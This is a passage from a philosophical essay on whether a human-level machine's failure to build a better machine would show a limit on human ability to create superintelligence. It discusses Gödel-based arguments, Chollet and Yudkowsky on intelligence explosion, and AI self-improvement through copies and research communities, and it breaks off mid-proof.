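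The objection is a bigger problem for optimists than for critics of the inference. Someone who predicts that the next machine will take off needs evidence that a threshold exists and that the machine will cross it. The inference holds only if M's failure settles what people can do, so a critic needs to show just that a threshold might lie between M and its makers.

To make a threshold testable, researchers would have to choose a measure of ability that does not depend on whether the machine improves itself, and name the critical level in advance. They would also have to specify the available resources because, as von Neumann insisted, it is meaningless to call a machine good or bad without saying what surroundings it operates in. They could measure introspection by how much better a model predicts its own behaviour than an outside model does. If models with high scores stopped improving as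 early as models with low scores, that would count against the informal claim that enough self-modelling brings sustained improvement. The claim that introspection is necessary would be weakened if a model with a very poor score kept improving for many rounds without outside help.

Researchers could also look for a threshold before any machine reaches it, by measuring what builders at several levels can make. If a machine at 60 can build only to 45, that result fits both b(x) = x²/80 and b(x) = 0.75x. Under the second rule there is no threshold, because every builder's best machine is a quarter less able than the builder, and humans at 100 can build nothing above 75. Testing a machine at 40 would help separate the rules, because it could build to 20 under the first and to 30 under the second. The result would still be an extrapolation, since a rule that fits machines at 40 and 60 may not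 hold for builders at 100.

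## Whether humans and machines share the same limits

Even if M matches its makers on every test they can devise, the parity premise could still be false, because tests show what M and people can do now, while the premise covers everything people could ever build. A defender of the inference might argue that people and machines have the same limits in principle, so whatever M can never do is also impossible for people. Logicians and philosophers have debated such limits since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly without self-improvement in mind.

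### Mechanism and the Church–Turing thesis

Mechanism is the view that human thought is computable, so a computer with the right program could reproduce all of it. The usual starting point is the Church–Turing thesis, which dates from work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following explicit rules with a pencil and unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove it, because "following explicit rules" is an informal idea, but Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, calls Turing's analysis convincing, and few logicians would disagree.

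The thesis covers only rule-following, so mechanism also requires that insight and invention be computable. The best argument for this is that the brain is a physical system, and computers seem able to simulate physical systems to any desired accuracy. However, in *Introduction*, an overview of the replies to Chalmers's paper on the singularity, Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield regards the brain as non-computational, and that the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely.

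The "yes" side of *Will AI Succeed?*, a planned debate book, puts the burden of proof on the doubters. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thought is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. Showing that thought is difficult to compute would not be enough, as Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They hold that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system, but he replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. This is a fair defence of mechanism, but it does not prove that all thought is computable.

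If people are machines, as mechanism holds, a limit on all machines is also a limit on people. The standard example is the halting problem. As *Uncertainty, incompleteness, chance, and design* (2013) recounts, Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If mechanism is true, no person can do this either, however long they live. Similarly, if no machine of any kind could build a better one, people could never build a machine better than themselves.

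A limit on one machine is much weaker than a limit on all machines. A chess program cannot translate French, but other programs can. Mechanism implies that people think by running some program, but not that they run the same program as M. M's failure shows only that its program, with the resources it had, did not lead to a better machine. Extending this limit to people requires the premise that it holds for every machine, and one machine's failure is very weak evidence for that.

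Mechanism supports parity between humans and machines in one sense. A computer is universal, so with enough memory and the right program, M could do whatever people can do. But M failed while running a different program, so its failure doesn't show how it would perform with the right one.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas thought he could prove mechanism false. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relied on the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Lucas's argument, with one step filled in, runs as follows:

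1. A machine starts from a definite set of assumptions and applies a definite set of rules. The statements it can produce as true therefore correspond to the theorems of a formal system.
2. If the system includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a sentence, G, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system".
3. If the system proved G, it could also check the proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G.
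4. G says that it is unprovable, and it is, so G is true.
5. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot produce G as true.
6. The machine therefore cannot do everything a mind can do. The method works on any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a mind.

One response is to build a second machine with G among its axioms. Lucas replied that the second machine has its own Gödel sentence, and so does the third. Engineers could also program a machine to apply Gödel's procedure to itself repeatedly, adding each new sentence as an axiom. But a finite rule would still generate all those axioms, so the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too, which a person can find by taking the rule into account.

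Turing had already objected that someone who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answered that he did not need to, because the question was not "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same." He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must name one definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds a truth that the machine cannot prove.

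In a 1967 article called *Human and Machine Logic*, Good asked how long a person could keep winning the game. After all the machines that whole numbers can count, there is another that includes everything in them, and more machines follow it. Mathematicians number these later machines with infinite ordinals, which continue the count past the whole numbers. To stay ahead, Lucas would have to name larger and larger ordinals. No mechanical rule can name all the ones he would need, and Good saw no reason to believe that people could either. If he is right, people eventually get stuck in the game just as machines do.

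The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in two books. According to *The non-algorithmic side of the mind* (2012), a sympathetic account, Penrose bases his view on people's ability to recognize that G is true when the system cannot prove it. Unlike Lucas, he looked for the source of this ability in physics, in quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The argument still has defenders, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) restates it as part of a case against artificial general intelligence.

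### Who can vouch for consistency

The main reply to Lucas is that Gödel's theorem proves only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, but to assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the machine is supposed to reproduce everything the person can do in arithmetic, then knowing that the machine is consistent means knowing that one's own reasoning is consistent, and people have no proof of that either.

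Cheng regards the popular version of the argument as a misreading of the theorem. Given any machine whose theorems are consistent, a mechanical procedure can produce a true sentence that the machine does not prove. But no mechanical procedure can tell, for every machine, whether its theorems are consistent. Someone who applied the first procedure to all machines would therefore sometimes apply it to inconsistent ones, for which it is not guaranteed to work.

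Cheng also gives a result from the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski that turns Lucas's argument against him. Anyone who follows a fixed rule for outdoing all consistent machines will end up in contradiction. Suppose Lucas has a fixed rule that, for every consistent machine, produces a sentence the machine does not. A machine, K, could follow the same rule and produce exactly the same sentences. If those sentences were consistent, K would be a consistent machine, and the rule would have to produce a sentence that K does not. But K produces everything the rule produces, so the sentences must be inconsistent. Lucas could say that a mind recognizes consistent machines without following a fixed rule, but that is close to what he set out to prove.

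Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, while people are selective about what they accept and drop a contradiction when they notice it. He called their inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". He admitted that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and that the same could conceivably happen to arithmetic. Still, he thought that a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds and could even "decide to be consistent" by resolving to remove any contradiction it finds.

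This seems the weakest part of the argument. A resolution to remove contradictions does not show that none are left, and Lucas needs to know that there are none before he can assert G. A person can also be in much the same position as the machine. If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. This does not show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are. The example is usually credited to the philosopher C. H. Whiteley. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas in the journal Philosophy, expressed doubt that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the issue.

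Most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, as Cheng reports, though they disagree about where the mistake lies.

### What a stalled machine would mean for Lucas

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. M could match people on every practical test and still lack something they have. The parity premise would then have no support, and M's failure to build a better machine would be no evidence of whether people can build one.

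People would not necessarily succeed where M failed. Lucas argued that people, unlike M, can recognize the truth of one peculiar sentence, G, but he conceded that the question M cannot answer is "niggling" and even trivial. This ability may have nothing to do with designing machines. M could even carry out Gödel's procedure and build a second machine that has G as an axiom, and that machine could prove G even though M cannot.

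Lucas also accepted that people might create artificial minds. Turing had compared minds to a pile of fissile material, which does little below a critical size and a great deal above it, and had suggested that some future machines might be above it. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex system might become unpredictable even in principle and start to have "a mind of its own". It would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because its behaviour would not follow from the operations of its parts. People could then bring minds into the world by building them as well as by having children. A reader could therefore accept everything Lucas says and still expect engineers to build a superintelligence, although it would not be a machine in his sense.

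### Bringsjord and super-Turing machines

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord uses the theory of computation to argue against Chalmers. A super-Turing machine, if one could exist, would solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem. As Chalmers summarizes the main argument, Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, so a sequence that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A secondary argument holds that people are super-Turing and AI is not, so AI can never reach the human level. In 2026 Bringsjord was still promoting a related paper, *The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds*, on his web page.

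Bringsjord's main argument resembles the premise that no machine can build a better one, where "better" means "in a higher computational class". But if people are in a higher class than computers, a limit on what computers can create need not apply to people. To extend the limit to people, Bringsjord adds that they use only Turing-level resources to create AI. Chalmers objects that Bringsjord gives no argument for this. If people are super-Turing, some non-computational process in nature presumably makes them so, and there is no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same process in an artificial system. The same response applies to Penrose's view, since quantum processes might do in a device whatever they do in a brain.

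Chalmers thinks that Turing-level systems might even be able to create super-Turing ones. The theory of computation rules this out only for a system limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could observe and manipulate the physical world might issue computable instructions for assembling a super-Turing machine, if nature contains the ingredients. Nobody has shown that it does, so Chalmers is disputing the claim that this is impossible, not predicting that it will happen.

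### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. These are problems about whether equations have whole-number solutions, and "absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them. He noted that both might be true.

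*Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024) describes Gödel as inclined to believe that the mind surpasses machines, because he rejected the idea of absolutely unsolvable problems, but aware that his theorems are consistent with mechanism. If the mechanist alternative were true, he wrote in a passage quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), the mind would be equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to understand completely its own functioning". According to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), there is a consensus that his argument for the disjunction is definitive, but no compelling evidence for or against either alternative.

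The disjunction is about an idealized mind. Actual people make mistakes, forget things and die, and a machine could store a list of all the theorems that people will ever prove. So the question makes sense only if one imagines a mathematician who never wears out, or treats humanity as a single continuing mathematician. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) warns that this idealization may introduce non-computability.

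An ordinary program can seem to solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve, if someone looks only at its final answers. To answer whether another program ever stops, it first says "runs forever", then runs that program and changes the answer if that program stops. Each answer is eventually correct and never changes again, but an observer can never be sure that "runs forever" is final. People also correct themselves over time, so an idealized mathematician, defined by the views people would eventually settle on, might seem to surpass every machine when the actual people do not.

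M's failure to improve itself does not show which alternative is true. Even if there are equations that humans can never prove, it does not follow that people can never design a better machine.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have no permanent intellectual superiors. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. His argument relies on the idea that systems tend to become universal in a jump. A tally system can record only small numbers conveniently, but a good system of numerals can represent any number, and a computer can run any program once it has a few basic operations. Deutsch thinks explanation is like this too. People evolved to survive on the savannah, yet they have worked out what happens inside stars, which suggests that their ability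 to explain is not limited to a fixed range of subjects.

He then asks what could put an explanation permanently beyond human reach. If the explanation requires more memory or speed than a brain has, people can use writing and computers. If it requires a new kind of reasoning, a universal computer can carry it out, as long as that reasoning consists of computation. A machine could therefore think faster or remember more than a person, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

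This position is the most favourable to parity. If M is a universal explainer, it could learn anything people could learn about building machines. But then its failure is hard to treat as permanent. If a better machine is possible and people could find out how to build it, so could M, and M has stopped only because it still lacks some knowledge, time or equipment. If M is not a universal explainer, it does not have human ability in Deutsch's sense, so its failure is not evidence of people's limits.

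Deutsch's view does support one version of the conclusion. If "better" means able to understand things that M never could, then nothing is better than a universal explainer, so people cannot build a machine that is. But this follows directly from Deutsch's thesis, and it would still follow if M had succeeded at every task anyone gave it.

The main objection to Deutsch's argument is that being able to follow any explanation step by step is different from being able to discover or grasp it. Yampolskiy records a disagreement of this kind. Some critics suggest that intelligence has an upper limit, and that minds at the limit differ only in speed and available information. Others define intelligence as the ability to find patterns, and argue that it has no upper limit because a pattern can always involve more variables. A person with enough paper could check a pattern with a million variables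 one line at a time without ever seeing it as a whole. Deutsch has a good case if that counts as understanding. Otherwise, a machine that sees such patterns at a glance might surpass people in a way that more paper could not fix. Deutsch's evidence also comes entirely from explanations that people have found, and they have no list of the ones they could never find.

### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn claimed that human understanding has limits. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, but that the property is natural and a different kind of mind might understand it.

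Although McGinn was not writing about machines that build machines, his idea easily extends to them, since the theory needed to design a superintelligence might be one that people can never understand. The best argument for taking closure seriously is the one Hall considered, that every other species has limits to what it can understand. A common reply is that a monkey cannot even ask what an electron is, while people can state the problems that puzzle them and invent mathematics for things they cannot picture, as in quantum mechanics. People may be unable to answer some of the questions they can ask, but their ability to ask them makes the comparison with monkeys less persuasive.

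If closure is real, what a mind can understand depends on how it works, so people and machines may have different limits. A machine that forms concepts differently might understand some things that people cannot, but it might also fail at problems that people can solve. M's failure might then reflect a limit that its makers do not share. The inference from M's failure to a human limit is strongest if M is an emulation of a human brain, because M would form concepts as the original person does and have the same blind spots. Even then, M's failure would be evidence about that person's limits, not those of everyone who might work on the problem.

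People might be able to build a superintelligence even if they could never understand the theory behind it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, in reply to Chalmers, that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force without much theoretical understanding, then experiment on the emulation to learn how it works. Artificial evolution and machine learning may not require self-knowledge either, because they could reach intelligence by a very different route from the human one.

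The four positions have different implications for a machine of human ability that stops improving:

| Position | Shared limits? | What the machine's failure implies about people |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | People share any limit that binds all machines | Little, because people may run a different program |
| Humans exceed machines (Lucas, Penrose, Bringsjord) | No | Nothing |
| Universal explainers (Deutsch) | Yes, if the machine is a universal explainer | No permanent limit, because the machine could still learn whatever people could |
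| Cognitive closure (McGinn) | Only where their minds form concepts in the same way | A limit for people only if they share the machine's closure |

### The same functions in different amounts of time

Most of these arguments are about what a system could do with unlimited time and memory. Two systems can be equal in that respect and still differ enormously in what they achieve. For example, two programs can compute the same function, which gives any number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. To find the hundredth number, the first program keeps the last two numbers and adds them to get the next, which takes 98 additions. The second works backwards, computing the 99th and 98th numbers separately and then doing the same for each of those, so it repeats most of its work and needs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ additions.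 On the same hardware, at a billion additions per second, the first program finishes in about a ten-millionth of a second, while the second takes about 11,000 years.

The better Fibonacci program came from someone finding a better method, not from a faster processor. Bringsjord himself stresses how much this matters. In an interview, Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he dismissed predictions of the singularity based on speed as "some kind of hardware fetish", because working out which process to run is harder than running it quickly.

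Chalmers rejects Bringsjord's assumption that superintelligence requires a higher computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be Turing-level systems, but they are not equally intelligent. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of the range of intelligence possible for such systems, so a machine may be able to be much more intelligent than people without being super-Turing.

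Humans and machines can share a limit and still differ greatly in practice. Wiedermann's *A computability argument against superintelligence* (2012) describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, some of them above the human level. According to Yampolskiy's account of this work, machines above that level are possible in theory but not in practice, because they would need information that no computation can supply. Wiedermann still expects future machines to solve the problems people can solve much faster and more reliably. He would not call such machines superintelligent, because he reserves the word for higher levels of the hierarchy. They might be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which is based on how well an intellect performs rather than which functions it can compute.

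The inference also depends on whether "can" means possible in principle or feasible in practice. In principle, a program that prints every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, would eventually print any design for an unbounded superintelligence that a person could write down. In practice the program is useless, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 binary digits, and a real design would surely be much longer. Yampolskiy describes a more refined search that tests all programs up to a given size and keeps those it can prove to be improvements, but he notes that it is not computationally feasible either.

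If "can" means "can with unlimited time and memory", parity is easy to defend, because nearly any computer could list every design that people could write down. But M could list them too, including designs for machines better than itself, so its failure so far would not show that it cannot produce one. If "can" means "can within a certain time and memory", M may really be unable to produce a better machine, but sharing the same limits in principle no longer implies parity. Even if people and M could compute exactly the same functions, people might find in ten years a design that M would not find in ten million.

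## One machine compared with human civilization

"Whatever humans can build" covers everything that billions of people could build together over centuries, with libraries, laboratories and factories, while M is usually one program on fixed hardware. No individual human could match that either. If an excellent AI researcher spent her life in a room with one computer and no books, colleagues or internet connection, and never built a machine more able than herself, we would not conclude that humanity could not build one.

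### Chollet's argument from humans to machines

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, used this contrast to argue against the intelligence explosion. Chollet published the argument in November 2017 as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In outline, it runs:

1. Intelligence does not belong to a brain alone. It comes from a brain, a body and an environment, which for people includes their culture.
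2. No single human brain has designed a greater intelligence. If one person could do it in a lifetime, somebody among the billions who have lived would have done it.
3. Civilization as a whole does improve intelligence, through books, mathematics, computers and science, and it may eventually produce machines more intelligent than any one person.
4. Each of those machines will be where individual people are now. It will contribute to civilization's progress, but it will not be able to design its own better.
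5. Civilization progresses at a roughly linear pace, so these contributions will not set off an explosion.

Chollet reasons from people to machines, the opposite direction from the inference considered here. He accepts that a machine cannot build a better machine by itself, but writes that civilization "will create superhuman AI". He does not claim that such AI would improve without limit. If he is right, M working alone would fail whether or not civilization could build something better, so its failure is very weak evidence about what civilization can build.

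He argues against an intelligence explosion, not against the idea that machines can improve. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, aims to create AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science.

In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter points out that the reasoning in the second step would also show that nobody will ever solve any unsolved problem. In 1900, it would have shown that no two brothers could build an aeroplane. Nearly all of Chollet's billions of people had no computer and were not trying to design an intelligence, so their failure is weak evidence. Chollet could fairly reply that the Wright brothers relied on the published work of earlier glider pioneers, and that this dependence on others is his point.

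### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He rejected Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

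Yudkowsky gave the example of predicting coin tosses. One rule might always give heads a 73% chance, which works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads in 225 tosses it gives 151/227, or about 67%, and it will learn the bias of any coin. A person is more general still, because they would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. None of these methods beats guessing on a fair coin, but they differ in how general they are. He is right about this, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than people.

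Chollet also argued that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that human children always had other people around, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them. Minds designed differently might need much less of this support. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself, and became far better than any human. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without civilization's accumulated knowledge. But Go has complete rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as its hardware allows. A program that designs AI has to build and test its designs, and it needs a reliable way to tell which is better.

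Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional achievements. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he suggested that many people have abilities like Einstein's but never meet the right problem at the right time. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly alike. Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from his life about a machine that differed from people by that much. Humans have been to the Moon, though even the most intelligent chimpanzees do not build rockets. This seems to me a decisive reply to any argument that takes the best humans as the limit for machines.

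Yudkowsky argued that to show no single machine could design a better one, Chollet would need a rule that no lone agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has by working hard on it. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo Zero both break this rule. Large groups of people can also be very inefficient. Yudkowsky gave the example of Garry Kasparov, who won a chess game against thousands of people coordinating their moves online, led by four chess masters.

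These examples refute the general rule, but they do not show that a lone machine could design a better one. Kasparov learned from generations of earlier players, and engineers built Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero. All three surpassed civilization at a game, but civilization had supplied their education or design.

Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster and had computers, but could not run new experiments in physics or biology. He thought progress might speed up only 50-fold, because they would have to wait for their computers. He thought processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research at most fivefold. Both figures are guesses, but if Chollet were right, thinking faster would make hardly any difference, which is difficult to believe.

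### Whether progress is linear

Chollet made his claim about the pace of progress before his 2017 essay. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) observed that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He attributed this to the first people in a field making the discoveries that are both important and easy, and leaving the rest to their successors.

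Chollet illustrated this with a simple model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on the most valuable discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this decline exponential and concluded that exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress.

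The figures do not fit an exponential decline, which would reduce the impact by the same proportion each time. Here the impact falls by 61% and then by 21%. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to a square-root law, where four times the effort gives twice the impact. Under that law, exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress until the field ran short of discoveries.

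Chollet used a similar model for an AI that researches AI. Each discovery makes it work faster, but the value of each new discovery shrinks by a constant factor, so the total it learns approaches a fixed limit and its progress slows towards zero. It could keep up a linear pace only if people supplied it with exponentially more computing power. The slowdown depends on the assumption that the value of discoveries shrinks this way, which he had no data to support. He also allowed that progress might look exponential at first if many big discoveries remained. In another interview, the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he called his view of self-improving AI an intuition and not a proof.

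Chollet cites evidence about science from Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries from different periods. By his account, the ratings were roughly flat over more than a century in physics, biology and medicine, which would mean that knowledge grew by about the same amount each decade.

Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) describes how the Elo ratings of chess computers rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, while a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

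Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet. But economic output also grows because there are more people, so it is a poor measure of how well civilization solves problems. Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he blamed human bureaucracies. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed, writing that science accelerates because its results help to produce more results, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers that then run simulations for physicists. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals change history, but thought that simulating even average humans, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would make discoveries come faster.

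Neither side has a measure of progress that the other would accept, so it is plausible but unproven that science has recently advanced at a roughly linear pace. Even if it has, that would do little to support the inference, because linear progress eventually passes every level if it continues. The doubt about whether it can continue comes from Chollet's claim that it needs exponentially growing resources.

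### Civilization as the builder

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in his 2021 New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The essay examines the fear that AI programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. *Until Its Time Comes*, a partly critical reply by de Vries, reports Chiang's thesis that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole and not in individuals. De Vries agrees with this thesis but qualifies the essay's title, saying that computers will not make themselves smarter if "left to their own devices".

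Chiang's title resembles the premise that a machine cannot build a better machine, but his thesis undermines the inference from that premise to the conclusion that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence. If improvement happens in civilization as a whole, one computer's failure to improve itself is no more surprising than one person's.

Salvaggio (2026) raises the same issue about AI development in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, but even there the model is only one part of what produces the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the whole research system as what improves, including the AI models used for research and the processes that generate, test, train and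 deploy their successors. Human researchers can remain part of that system.

That model separates several influences on the pace of improvement:

- the recursive gain, or how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research
- the delay before an improvement in AI feeds back into research
- operational closure, which can be high even with many people involved, provided that they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently
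- frontier hardness, or how much harder direct improvements become as capability rises

The same M could therefore seem stuck if its laboratory took a year to test each idea, but make steady progress if each test took a day. Of the four influences, only frontier hardness looks like an obstacle that people would necessarily face too.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes an older example of such a system from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design new chips, and the faster chips make the next round of design easier. No chip designs its successor alone, but the chips keep getting better. Naam pointed out that this feedback did not become a runaway process, since Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy.

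Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly. If he is right, AI can keep improving with people's help but not yet on its own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of the feedback and concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

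### A community of machines

So far the comparison favours people because M is alone. But M does not have to stay alone, which is the best answer a defender of the inference can give.

M's owners can copy it. Each new human researcher takes about 20 years to grow up and another ten to become an expert, while a copy of M would know everything M knows as soon as there was hardware to run it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that simulated human minds could expand very rapidly as more hardware was produced, even if none of them became more intelligent.

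Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that each year hardware becomes 1.5 times cheaper, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of three. They round the combined growth of about 11-fold a year down to ten. After ten years at that rate, people could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. The trends may not last, and the researchers warn that more advanced systems might each need far more computing power.

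The owners can also speed M up. Hall predicted a 1,000-fold speedup by ten years after the first human-level AI. At that speed, a 50-year career would take 18 days. Laboratory experiments would still take as long as they do now, so Yudkowsky's lower guess of 50-fold is a useful caution.

They can also edit it by enlarging its memory, connecting it directly to other software or specializing it for programming. Editing matters partly because a million identical copies of M might all pursue the same mistaken idea. Hall notes that any learner starts with a bias towards certain kinds of explanation, and that a single mind can get stuck with the wrong one. A scientific community can try many biases until somebody finds one that fits, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift against the accepted view in his field. The copies' owners would have to edit them, or train them on different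 material, to get the same variety.

Hall considers the scientific community the most compelling evidence that unlimited learning is possible. Individual people learn slowly, forget and die, but the community as a whole does not have these limits. It has repeatedly replaced its basic theories and reached ideas, such as planets spinning through space, that contradict human intuitions about up, down and solid ground. Hall sees no upper bound on what it could learn. He argues that if people can build a machine of human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. Human-level machines would therefore be enough for unlimited self-improvement.

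The argument has two weak points. A few centuries of success do not show that science has no upper bound. And emulating a scientific community takes more than a large number of minds, because scientists also need instruments, materials and time for experiments. Hall accepts a practical version of this point. He thinks unlimited feedback requires a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than many people imagine. He would expect the first human-level machine to fail if it worked alone.

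Copying also makes it harder to satisfy the premise that M cannot build a better machine. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans, and they suggest that one might emerge from a large collective of AI agents. If such a collective counts as a machine, an M that can copy itself may already be able to build a better machine, even if no member of the collective is better than M. If the collective does not count as a machine, people might create a superintelligence out of many Ms even though M cannot build a better machine.

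### If the community also failed

Suppose a large and varied community of Ms had everything that human researchers have, including scientific records, laboratories, chip factories and decades to work, and still never built a machine better than M. Parity would then be much more plausible, because neither isolation nor a lack of equipment could explain the failure.

Hypothetical numbers show how much stronger the evidence would be if a community of Ms failed to build a better machine than if a lone M failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human civilization can build a machine better than M. If it can, suppose a lone M would still have a 98% chance of failing, but a well-supplied community of Ms would have only a 10% chance. If civilization cannot, suppose both would certainly fail. The lone M's failure would then raise the probability that civilization cannot build a better machine from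 50% to 50.5%, while the community's failure would raise it to 91%.

People cannot build anything better than M if the community cannot, human civilization is no more capable than the community, and the same builder function applies to both.

Even then, the case would be incomplete, because the Ms might share a blind spot from how people trained them, one that people themselves might not have. A community that failed for 30 years might also succeed in the next 30. Its failure would still be a problem for Hall, who expects a community of research-level machines to be able to improve without limit.

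## Proofs that no builder can surpass itself

Only a proof, not a record of failure of any length, could establish that a builder will never make something better than itself. Several writers have argued that no builder of any kind can surpass itself, which for the builder function means that b(x) ≤ x for every x. If a proof of this covered people, nobody would need M's failure as evidence, because every chain of builders that people started would stay at or below the human level.

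A proof that covers only builders who obey some special rule supports the inference much less, because it might explain why M failed without showing that M's makers would fail too.

### The contradiction argument

Yampolskiy sketches the shortest of these proofs in his 2015 survey of obstacles to self-improvement. With the steps separated, it runs:

1. A program, R, cannot solve a certain problem.
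2. Suppose R changes its own code, and the changed version solves the problem.
3. R made the change, so the change counts as part of R's process of solving the problem.
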